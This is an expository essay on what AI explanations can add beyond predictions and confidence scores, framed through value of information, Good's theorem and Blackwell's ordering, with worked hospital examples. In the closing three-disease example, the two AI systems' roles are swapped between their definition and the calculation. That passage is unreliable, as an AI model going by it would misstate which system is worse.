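# What AI explanations can add beyond predictions: limits from the value of information

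## The question and the terms it uses

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning research that develops methods for showing why a model produced a particular output. Hospitals, lenders and other organisations use AI systems to support decisions that people still make themselves. Designers often attach an explanation to a prediction because they expect people to use the prediction better if they can see the reasons behind it. Whether people do so depends partly on what they can learn from the explanation that they could not already learn from the prediction, the system's stated confidence, or the case itself.

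Suppose a doctor is looking at a chest scan that an AI system has classified as showing disease, with a score of 0.9. The system has also produced a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the result. The doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy, and with the score alone she would order one. The heatmap can improve her decisions only if seeing it would change what she does for at least some patients.

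### The terms on one case

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe nearly the same case in the language of decision theory. The *state* is the fact that determines how good an action turns out to be and that the person does not know when she acts. Here, it is whether the patient has the disease. The *actions* are to order the biopsy or not. The *payoff* is a number for each pairing of action and state. In their version, a biopsy on an ill patient scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount ε, between 0 and 1, because nobody observes the state without the procedure. This scale is crude, since skipping the biopsy scores the same whether the patient is ill or healthy, but it connects evidence to action. If p is the probability of disease, the biopsy has an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the doctor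 should order it whenever p is above ε. Guo and colleagues set ε at 0.5 for a demonstration on hospital data. The doctor's probability of 0.9 is far above that threshold, so the heatmap would change her decision only if it brought her probability below 0.5.

A *signal* is anything the person observes before acting, such as the scan, the prediction, the score or the heatmap. Each is judged by how far seeing it moves the probability of disease. In an invented example, 100 patients have a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are ill. For 10 of the 100, the heatmap highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film instead of lung tissue. If only 4 of those 10 are ill, seeing the odd heatmap lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, and she should not order the biopsy. If 7 of the 10 are ill, she still learns something, because the probability drops to 0.7, but she orders the biopsy anyway.

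The *score*, also called confidence, is the probability that the AI system attaches to its prediction or to each possible state. A score is *calibrated* if, among cases with the score c, a fraction c turn out as predicted. For example, nine in ten patients with a calibrated score of 0.9 for disease have it. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and a calibrated score need not vary from case to case. A system that is right 66% of the time could attach 0.66 to every prediction and be perfectly calibrated, but the score would not help the doctor tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

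That difference matters in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) randomly assigned 110 participants to five AI systems. Four of the systems had the same accuracy, 0.66, but differed in how well their confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones. Participants' average accuracy after advice ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 across those four groups, and was higher where the separation was better. The groups were small, with 21 to 23 people each. Still, the result gives a reason to check, in any experiment on explanations, how good a score the participants already had, because an explanation has more room to help when the score is poor.

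*Private information* is what the person knows about the case that is not in the model's input. The doctor may have examined the patient, or may know that he had surgery on the same lung ten years ago. In their notation, Guo and colleagues split the features of a case into those the model receives and those only the human can see.

### Kinds of explanation

An *explanation* is extra output meant to show why the model predicted as it did. Guo and colleagues define it as a function of the model's input and its prediction, a definition that takes in several quite different products:

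- Feature weights give each part of the input a number for its share in the prediction. The method LIME gets them by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one around the case at hand, and SHAP by dividing the prediction among the features with a rule from cooperative game theory. On an image, such weights become a heatmap.
- Example-based explanations show similar cases that the model classifies the same way, or contrasting ones that it classifies differently. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have flipped the prediction.
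- Written rationales set out reasons for the prediction in prose, nowadays usually from a large language model.
- Summaries of internal features list the patterns that were active inside the model as it processed the case. Researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into parts a person can try to label.

Most of these are supposed to help in a different way from a score. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman distinguishes two ways a signal can help. It can inform the person about the state directly, as a probability that the prediction is correct does. It can also help the person indirectly, by letting her get more out of the features and the prediction than she could alone, for instance by comparing the model's use of the scan with her own. Feature weights mainly help indirectly. Hullman finds it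 ironic that researchers often leave the measurement of uncertainty out of explainable AI, although it informs people directly.

People also want explanations for reasons other than better decisions, such as accountability. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI system rejected an applicant because her being transgender made her job less secure, and who therefore grants the loan. The explanation changes what the officer thinks the decision should achieve, without correcting his estimate of whether the applicant will repay. The value of information does not capture this change because it applies only to decisions whose payoffs are fixed in advance.

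### Three comparisons

Claims that explanations help people often leave out what the alternative was. There are at least three candidates, and they give very different answers.

The comparison most favorable to explanations is between people who receive a prediction with an explanation and people who work unaided. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles. He reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People given both the prediction and the explanation performed better than those working unaided, with a g of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This difference includes the prediction's entire effect as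 well as anything the explanation added.

A stricter test gives both groups the prediction and score, but gives only one group the explanation. The effect then nearly disappears. Haag's estimate for explained against unexplained AI support is 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16), from 7,706 participants. When he left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag's comparison does not fully isolate what explanations add to a score, because his comparison group mixes people who saw only a prediction with people who also saw the system's confidence. If explanations partly duplicate the information in a score, 0.09 may overstate what they add to it.

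Individual experiments give similar results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analyses data from a 2024 paper in which expert dermatologists did no better with explained AI advice than with plain AI advice. On the same data, combining human and AI judgements made independently of each other raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI itself. In an exploratory comparison, this share was about the same among participants who read a neutral written rationale, and lower among those who read one designed to persuade.

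The strictest alternative is a person who has the prediction, the score and the full input. Guo and colleagues take the input and the prediction as their baseline, and they prove that an ideal reader of both gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Participants in the experiments usually have the input too, because they can see the case itself, such as a hotel review or a photograph of a skin lesion. But they lack the ideal reader's ability to extract everything relevant from it and her knowledge of how each signal relates to the state. When an explanation of this type improves their decisions, it is probably because they could not use all of the information they already had.

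### When an explanation can help

The central claim is that an explanation improves the doctor's decision only if it signals when the model is wrong, lets her use something the model lacks, or does work that she could not do herself.

The heatmap on the metal marker is an example of signalling error. Among patients with a score of 0.9, it picks out those for whom the model is less reliable, which the score alone does not do. A heatmap can also be useful in combination with the doctor's private information. Suppose it highlights a shadow in the upper left lung, which would look reasonable to anyone else. The doctor knows that the patient had surgery there and that scar tissue casts such shadows. Combined with that knowledge, the heatmap is evidence that the model made a mistake, though it would not be on its own. Finally, a heatmap can spare the doctor work. A scan holds far more detail than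 she can inspect in the time available, and the heatmap may draw her attention to a small nodule that she would otherwise have missed, though an ideal reader would have found it without help.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no evidence that explanations expose wrong predictions by giving visibly bad reasons for them. Participants saw the AI prediction first and the explanation afterwards, so the study could measure the explanation's added effect separately. When the prediction was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study was too imprecise to exclude a moderate difference between the two situations (the odds ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.86), so it doesn't show that explanations fail to expose errors.

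### The empirical puzzle

The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, before generative AI was common in such experiments. (Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half with explanations, but the 370 are effect sizes, and 142 of them, or 38%, involved an explanation.) People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations did not significantly change either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without, and the gap to the better of human or AI was −0.25 with and −0.21 without. Showing the system's confidence made no significant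 difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus on other factors, such as the type of task. However, their figures compare different experiments, so explanations could help in some settings and harm in others, and the effects would cancel out in the average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of human or AI, by 0.35. Unlike in the earlier analysis, experiments that included an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This result is exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors examined, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in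 other respects. It may also reflect a change in what counts as an explanation, since a language model's written answer can include medical facts the reader did not know, while a heatmap can only highlight parts of the scan.

The way researchers ran the earlier experiments may also help explain the puzzle. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) recoded the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. In conditions with explanations but no such feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of human or AI by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This fits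 the theory, in which a signal is useful only to someone who knows how it relates to the state. A doctor who never hears how her patients fared has no way to discover that a heatmap on the metal marker means the AI's prediction may be unreliable. However, none of the 10 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

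## What information is worth in a decision

Experiments on explanations measure how much people's decisions improved. To judge whether an improvement is disappointing, we also need to know how much improvement was possible. Statisticians and engineers developed a way to calculate this in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to help businesses decide whether a survey or test was worth its cost. The same calculation applies to an AI system's score or explanation.

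In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) start from the action a person would choose without further information. For each possible test result, they ask how much her expected payoff would rise if she changed her action in response. A result that leaves her action unchanged has zero value. The value of the test is the average of these increases, weighted by the probability of each result.

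### One hundred patients

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients and knows that 30 of them are ill, but not which ones. The payoff is 1 for treating an ill patient, 0 for treating a healthy patient, and 0.5 for not treating a patient, whether ill or healthy. These are the payoffs of the biopsy example with ε = 0.5. The total payoff is 30 if she treats everyone and 50 if she treats nobody, so without further information she treats nobody.

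If she knew exactly who was ill, she would treat those 30 patients and leave the other 70 alone, for a total of 30 × 1 + 70 × 0.5 = 65. The difference of 15, or 0.15 per patient, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). Where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and E is the average over states:

EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The doctor chooses after learning the state in the first term and before learning it in the second. The entire 15 comes from the ill patients, who gain 0.5 each because she treats them once she knows they are ill. She leaves the healthy patients untreated either way.

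No real signal about the state can be worth more than the EVPI. The engineer Ronald Howard made this point in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most one should pay the clairvoyant is also the most one should pay for any study of that quantity.

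Now suppose that an AI system gives 20 of the patients a score of 0.9 and the other 80 a score of 0.15. The scores are calibrated, so 18 of the 20 are ill and 12 of the 80. The doctor treats the 20, which pays 18, and leaves the 80 untreated, which pays 40. The total is 58, so the score is worth 8, a little over half of the EVPI. For any signal V with possible values v, the general formulas are:

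R(V) = E over v of [max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]]

Value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the *rational benchmark*, the expected payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees V and knows how it relates to the state. R(∅) is her expected payoff with no signal. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the expected value of sample information, because they had mostly statistical samples in mind. Guo and colleagues use the same payoffs in their demonstration on hospital data. They estimate the value of the case features, including the chest X-ray, at about 0.12 per case, roughly a quarter of the payoff from the best fixed action. They grouped similar cases together to avoid overfitting, so the full features could be worth somewhat more.

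### Adding an explanation to the score

The value of a second signal is the rise in the rational benchmark when the person already has the first:

Value of the explanation, given the score = R(score, explanation) − R(score)

The same subtraction works with other starting points. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from a person's existing decisions instead of the score, to estimate how much a new signal could add to the information those decisions already reflect.

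Suppose an explanation splits the 20 high-scoring patients into two groups of ten, with all ten ill in the first group and eight ill in the second. The probability of illness rises from 0.9 to 1 for the first group and falls to 0.8 for the second. Both are above 0.5, so the doctor still treats all 20 and the total stays at 58. She knows more about each of these patients, but the explanation is worth nothing for this decision. For a similar reason, Howard criticised attempts to apply Claude Shannon's measure of information to decisions. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally likely.

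A different explanation picks out 20 of the 80 low-scoring patients, including all 12 who are ill. The probability of illness for these 20 patients rises from 0.15 to 0.6, so the doctor now treats them. They contribute 12 instead of 10, which raises the total to 60, so this explanation is worth 2.

An explanation's value on its own can be a poor guide to what it adds to a score. Suppose the first explanation marks the ten patients who are certainly ill, and the doctor has no score. She would treat those ten and nobody else, for a total of 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, a gain of 5. If she already has the score, the explanation adds nothing, because she would treat those ten anyway. Guo and colleagues estimated what several kinds of explanation were worth on their own in the chest X-ray task. Similar and contrasting examples were worth more than LIME or SHAP weights, and all were worth far less than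 the features. These estimates do not show which kind would add most to a score, and Guo and colleagues caution that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

Two signals can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. Its costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs would add 1/96, learning the competing bid would add 27/96, and learning both would add 29/96. Learning its costs is therefore worth 2/96 if the company already knows the competing bid, twice as much as if it doesn't. Once it knows that bid, it can win any contract it wants by bidding just below it, and knowing its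 costs lets it avoid the contracts that would lose money.

### Why free information cannot lower the expected payoff

None of these values can be negative for an ideal decision maker. The best-known proof is in a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Good showed that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected payoff as acting on less, provided the extra evidence is free. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

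The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let f(a, v) be the probability of signal v multiplied by the expected payoff of action a given v. Without the signal, the person has to choose one action for all values of v. With it, she can choose separately for each value. The theorem is then a fact about sums and maxima:

sum over v of [max over a of f(a, v)] ≥ max over a of [sum over v of f(a, v)]

The left side is at least as large because the action that is best overall is still available at every v, and the decision-maker switches only where another action yields more. In the example, treating yields 18 in the high-scoring group and 12 in the low-scoring group, while not treating yields 10 and 40. A doctor who must choose the same action for everyone gets the larger of 18 + 12 and 10 + 40, which is 50. A doctor who can choose by group gets 18 + 40 = 58. The two sides are equal when a single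 action is best, or ties for best, at every value of the signal. By the same reasoning within each score group, a second signal cannot have a negative value either.

The theorem is about averages, and even an ideal decision maker will do worse in some cases because of what she learned. When the second explanation leads the doctor to treat 20 more patients, the 12 who are ill gain 0.5 each and the 8 who are healthy lose 0.5 each, for a net gain of 2. Howard found the same pattern for his bidding company in a 1967 sequel, where learning the company's costs would leave its profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and reduce it with probability 7/32. So examples of an explanation leading people to worse decisions do not show that it has no value, unless the losses outweigh the gains elsewhere.

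Good's proof requires that the evidence be free, that observing it not affect the state or the payoffs, and that the person update her probabilities by Bayes' rule. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who are unsure exactly what they have observed. *Can free evidence be bad* concludes that the result does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, at least under the existing decision theories for such beliefs that the paper treats as plausible. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the remaining exceptions. The received view, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that they all involve a hidden cost of learning, which leaves the principle intact. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the general conclusion as plainly false and looks for the fault in the proof's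 assumptions. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because evidence with a hidden cost is not free in Good's sense.

The theorem also does not apply to a person who misjudges how the signal relates to the state. For example, suppose the detail in a heatmap is unrelated to the accuracy of the prediction. A doctor who trusts the prediction more when the heatmap looks detailed can then make worse decisions with the heatmap than without it.

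### How the value depends on the payoffs

In the example, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above the payoff of not treating. Changing this payoff changes which signals are worth having. Only this payoff varies in the table, while the patients, the score and both explanations stay the same.

| Payoff of not treating | Total without information | Gain from the score | Further gain from splitting the high scores | Further gain from splitting the low scores | Gain from perfect information |
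|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

When the payoff from not treating is only 0.1, the score is worthless, because even a patient with a score of 0.15 should be treated. The explanation that splits the low scores is worth 6, because it identifies 60 patients who are certainly healthy and whom the doctor need not treat. When the payoff is 0.9, the explanation that splits the high scores is worth more, because only patients who are almost certainly ill should be treated and it identifies ten of them. Perfect information is worth most when the payoff is 0.3, which is the share of patients who are ill. Treating everyone and treating nobody then have the same payoff, so without a signal the doctor has no reason to prefer either.

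An experiment that scores participants on accuracy in a two-way choice sets the threshold at 0.5. An explanation that adds nothing in that experiment may still be valuable in a clinic that treats at a much lower probability, and the reverse can also happen. Neither explanation in the table is better at every payoff, so ranking them in general would require comparing them across all decisions.

### Clinical prediction models and the cost of advice

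Medical researchers have applied the theory to models that predict a patient's risk. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, used it to measure the harm done by developing a model on too few patients. They define perfect information as knowing the correct risk for each patient, which would still leave the doctor unsure whether the patient will die.

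Their payoff measure is *net benefit*, which counts the patients the model rightly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each one it selects unnecessarily. The penalty depends on the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 2% accepts 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the penalty for each unnecessary treatment is 1/49. The payoffs in the 100-patient example can be converted to this scale by subtracting ε, the payoff of not treating, from each and dividing by 1 − ε. Treating an ill patient then has a payoff of 1, treating a healthy one has a payoff of −ε/(1 − ε), and not treating has a payoff of 0.

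*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021), a preprint, includes a case study on predicting deaths after a heart attack. At the 2% threshold, a model developed on 1,000 patients gained 0.0006 in net benefit per patient, only a little over half of the 0.0011 that the correct risks would have gained. The difference, 0.0005, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The EVPI shrank as the sample grew, and it reached zero only at thresholds above 85%, which are too high for doctors to use.

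*Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* examines whether a hospital system should collect more data before adopting an existing model, when it is uncertain whether using the model is better than alternatives such as treating everyone. For heart attack patients in the United States, using the model was the best choice on current evidence, with a net benefit 0.0020 higher than treating everyone. The EVPI was again 0.0005, which over a year of US heart attacks is equivalent to 400 patients correctly selected for treatment, or 19,600 unnecessary treatments avoided.

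Real studies provide less than perfect information. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* values a validation study of 1,000 patients at 0.00101 in net benefit per future patient. This is about twice the EVPI in the other analysis. A study can't be worth more than perfect information when both are valued from the same existing data, so the two analyses presumably started from different amounts of data.

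All these figures are gains before costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of a study from its value to get its expected net gain. A hospital system pays for a validation study once and can spread the cost over every later patient, but it must pay for collecting the model's inputs and reading its output for each patient. The model's advantage of 0.0020 over treating everyone is equivalent to avoiding about one unnecessary treatment for every ten patients. The model is worth using only if collecting its inputs and reading its output costs less per patient than about a tenth of the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

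Reading an explanation is also worthwhile only if it adds more to the payoff than the reading takes away, and the gain is usually smaller. In the 100-patient example, the useful explanation adds 2 in total at the original payoffs. If the doctor reads it only for the 80 low-scoring patients, she breaks even when each reading reduces the payoff by 0.025. If each reading reduces it by 0.03, she would do better with the score alone.

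## Comparing forms of AI advice across all decisions

A hospital that buys an AI system must choose whether to show doctors only the predicted diagnosis, a score, or a score with an explanation. Doctors will use the same display for many decisions with different payoffs, which nobody can list in advance. In the 100-patient example, which of two explanations was better depended on the payoff of not treating, so comparing them at one payoff does not settle the choice. In papers published in 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision.

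### Signals as tables

Blackwell described a signal by a table, which he called an experiment. The table has a row for each state and a column for each value of the signal. Each entry is the probability of that value in that state, so every row adds up to 1. The table does not include payoffs or the share of patients in each state.

In an invented example, an AI system scores 200 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It gives each of the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to 50 patients. The scores are calibrated, so these groups contain 45, 30, 20 and 5 ill patients.

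| State | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Suppose the screen shows only a label, which is "ill" for scores above 0.5 and "healthy" for the rest.

| State | "Ill" | "Healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Healthy | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Adding up columns of the first table gives the second. The label is a *garbling* of the score, which means that someone who sees only the score could produce the label, either by a fixed rule (as here) or by adding noise unrelated to the state. The label's table is the score's table multiplied by a matrix G, which gives the probability of each label for each score. For a fixed rule, G contains only zeros and ones. If the screen swapped the label at random for one patient in ten, G would contain 0.9 and 0.1.

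This definition depends only on the tables, so a label from another company's system is also a garbling of the score if it has the same table, even though nobody computed it from the score. Such a label could still be useful alongside the score, because the two systems may make different mistakes. An explanation that ranks below the score on its own could also be useful alongside it.

### Blackwell's theorem

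Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is worth at least as much as a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, credit the version for finite tables to Sherman and Stein. They also show why the ranking does not depend on how common each state is, as long as every state is possible. Halving the probability of illness affects the doctor's choices in the same way as scaling the payoffs down for ill patients and up for healthy ones, and the theorem already covers all payoffs. A hospital with fewer ill patients can therefore use the same ranking if the tables still hold there.

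One direction of the proof is short. A doctor who sees the score can work out the label herself, simulating any noise in the garbling, and then do whatever she would have done with the label alone. In each state, she takes each action with the same probability as she would with only the label, so her expected payoff is the same. Her best use of the score is therefore at least as good as her best use of the label.

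The other direction is harder, and it helps to think of a signal as a distribution of beliefs. After seeing a signal, the doctor has a new probability of illness, called her *posterior*. The label gives her a posterior of 0.75 for half of the patients and 0.25 for the other half. Posteriors always average to the probability she started with, here 0.5. For a given decision, let φ(p) be the expected payoff of the best action when the probability of illness is p. The expected payoff of any single action is a straight line in p, and φ follows whichever line is highest, so it is a convex function, one that never bends downwards. The rational benchmark for a signal V, as Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, also writes it in a more general form, is the average of φ over the posteriors:

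R(V) = E[φ(p)]

Garbling pools groups of patients and replaces their posteriors with the average. The label, for instance, pools the patients at 0.9 and 0.6 into one group at 0.75. The value of a convex function at an average is never higher than the average of its values at the individual points, so pooling cannot raise the expected payoff.

Now suppose that one signal is worth at least as much as another in every decision. Any convex function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by the highest of several straight lines, and each such set of lines defines a decision problem. The average of every convex function must therefore be at least as high over the stronger signal's posteriors as over the weaker signal's. This requires the stronger signal's posteriors to be a *mean-preserving spread* of the weaker signal's, meaning that each posterior of the weaker signal splits into posteriors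 of the stronger one that average to it. Reversing the split gives the rule for pooling the stronger signal into the weaker one, which is the garbling.

It is harder to prove that garbling is the only way one signal can be at least as good as another for every decision. One proof starts with all the tables that a doctor could produce by garbling the stronger signal, which form a convex set. If the weaker signal's table were outside this set, a flat surface would separate the two, and the surface's coefficients would be the payoffs of a decision in which the supposedly weaker signal did better.

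### Which formats can be ranked

The full score ranks above both the label and any rounded version of the score. But a rounded score does not always rank above the label. Suppose the screen shows "high" for a score of 0.9, "medium" for both 0.6 and 0.4, and "low" for 0.1.

| State | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The label marks 100 patients, 75 of whom are ill. A doctor who sees only the three risk levels cannot match this, because the best 100 patients she can choose are the 50 at high risk and any 50 at medium risk, and only 70 of them are ill. She also cannot produce the three levels from the label, because 90% of the high-risk group is ill and no mixture of the label's two groups is more than 75% ill. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so by the theorem each must be better for some decision.

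Explanations can be compared in the same way. Suppose an explanation flags 25 of the 50 patients with a score of 0.6, and 10 of those flagged are ill, compared with 20 of the other 25. The table below shows the total payoff for each format when treating an ill patient has a payoff of 1 and treating a healthy one has a payoff of 0.

| Payoff of not treating | Label | Three levels | Full score | Label and explanation | Score and explanation |
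|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 120 | 125 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 165 | 165 | 165 | 165 |

The score with the explanation ranks at least as high as the score alone, because the score alone is a garbling of the two together. They would rank equally if, among patients with the same score, the explanation varied only for reasons unrelated to the state, because the score would then be sufficient. The label with the explanation cannot be ranked against the full score, because it is worth 2.5 more when not treating yields 0.5 but 5 less when not treating yields 0.2.

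At each payoff in the table, the full score only matches the better of the label and the three levels, but it has an advantage when one display has to serve several decisions. If the doctor uses the same screen for one decision where inaction has a payoff of 0.5 and another where it has a payoff of 0.8, the full score is worth 290 in total, and the label and the three levels are worth 285 each. Wang instead studies a person who learns what the decision is and then chooses one source to consult. A choice between two sources is at least as good as a third source in every decision exactly when some lottery that picks one of the two, and discloses which, ranks above the third in the Blackwell order. The doctor has this kind of choice when a screen lets her decide which explanation to open.

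### Why more information can mean worse decisions

Information theory has a similar result about processing signals. The *mutual information* between a state S and a signal V is the average reduction in uncertainty about S from seeing V:

I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V)

H is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S | V) is the average entropy left after seeing V. If W is a garbling of V, then I(S; W) ≤ I(S; V). This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it means that processing a signal cannot add information about the state.

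This inequality follows from the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem. Negative entropy is a convex function of the posterior, so mutual information is the value of the signal in one decision problem. In that problem, a person states a probability for each state and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes Blackwell's theorem as in some sense stronger than the inequality. The theorem covers every payoff and holds in both directions, whereas a signal with more mutual information can be worth less for some decisions. In the example, the three levels carry 0.27 bits about illness and the label carries 0.19, yet the label is worth more when the payoff for not treating is 0.5.

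Signals with the same mutual information can also differ in value. An example in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) can be put in terms of two medical tests for patients who are equally likely to be ill or healthy. One test clears every healthy patient but misses one ill patient in ten. The other catches every ill patient but raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in ten. Both are right 95% of the time. If a correct decision is worth 2 for an ill patient and 1 for a healthy one, the expected payoff is 1.4 with the first test and 1.45 with the second. Swapping the two values reverses the ranking.

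Rauh and colleagues also give a more surprising example, in which the signal with more information is worth nothing. The example has three states, which we call healthy, infection and tumour. The table restates the example's probabilities as counts out of eight patients.

| Signal | Value | Healthy | Infection | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
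| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The doctor can prescribe antibiotics or operate. The payoff is 1 for the right treatment of an infection or a tumour and 0 otherwise, including for any treatment of a healthy patient. With signal A, she prescribes antibiotics when A is 0 and operates when A is 1, and treats four of the eight patients correctly. With signal B, she can treat only three correctly, which is no better than prescribing antibiotics to everyone. Yet B carries 0.66 bits about the patient's condition and A only 0.31. Much of B's information is about who is healthy, and knowing that doesn't increase the payoff.

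The two signals are equally good evidence of a tumour. In both, every tumour patient has value 1, as do two of the other six patients. Signal A contains no other information, since healthy and infected patients are equally common at each value. The process behind B would produce A if it could register only whether a patient has a tumour. So blurring the state before the signal arises can improve decisions, unlike blurring the signal afterwards. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because nobody could compute A from B. It also means that a developer who ranks explanations by their mutual information with the diagnosis could put the less useful one first.

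### Testing every threshold

With two states, two signals can be compared across all decision problems using only the functions (p − t)₊, which are zero up to a threshold t and then rise in a straight line. Any continuous convex function of a single probability is a straight line plus a weighted sum of these functions, or a limit of such sums. The straight line has the same average under both signals because both sets of posteriors average to the same starting probability, so it is enough to compare the average of (p − t)₊ at every t. Each comparison is a choice between treating and not treating, where not treating has a payoff of t, so the full test extends the payoff table above to every value between 0 and 1.

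In their paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues use this shortcut to compare AI models. They express each choice as a *V-shaped scoring rule*, which pays a person who reports a probability according to which side of a threshold μ it falls on. For μ up to 0.5, an ideal reader with posterior p expects a payoff of

1/2 + |p − μ| / (2(1 − μ))

The graph of this payoff is a V with its point at μ, and the rule for higher thresholds is a mirror image. Guo and colleagues tested five models that predict heart problems from chest X-rays, using 12,229 images held back from training and thresholds in steps of 0.01. VisionTransformer had the highest value at every threshold, and Inception v3 had the lowest. They concluded that VisionTransformer ranks above all the other models in the Blackwell order and Inception v3 ranks below them. The values are estimates from a sample, so a very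 small lead at some threshold could be due to chance. The same test can compare explanations if each is combined with the score, or with the decisions people already make.

Guo and colleagues define these rules for a state that is either 0 or 1, but they do not mention this limit when they state the result. With three states, the test can give the wrong answer. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this with an example, restated here using three equally likely diseases. One AI system names the disease in half of all cases and gives no answer in the rest. Another always rules out one of the two diseases the patient does not have, chosen at random. In any choice between two actions, the first system is worth at least as much as the second.

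Suppose there are three drugs, each dangerous for a different one of the three diseases. A drug scores −5 for a patient with that disease and 1 for anyone else. If the first system has ruled out a disease, the doctor can safely give the drug that is dangerous only for that disease, so she always scores 1. With the second system, she scores 1 when it names the disease and expects −1 when it gives no answer, for an average of 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2 for this average, which gives the same ranking.) The second system is therefore worse in this decision with three actions, even though it passed every test with two.

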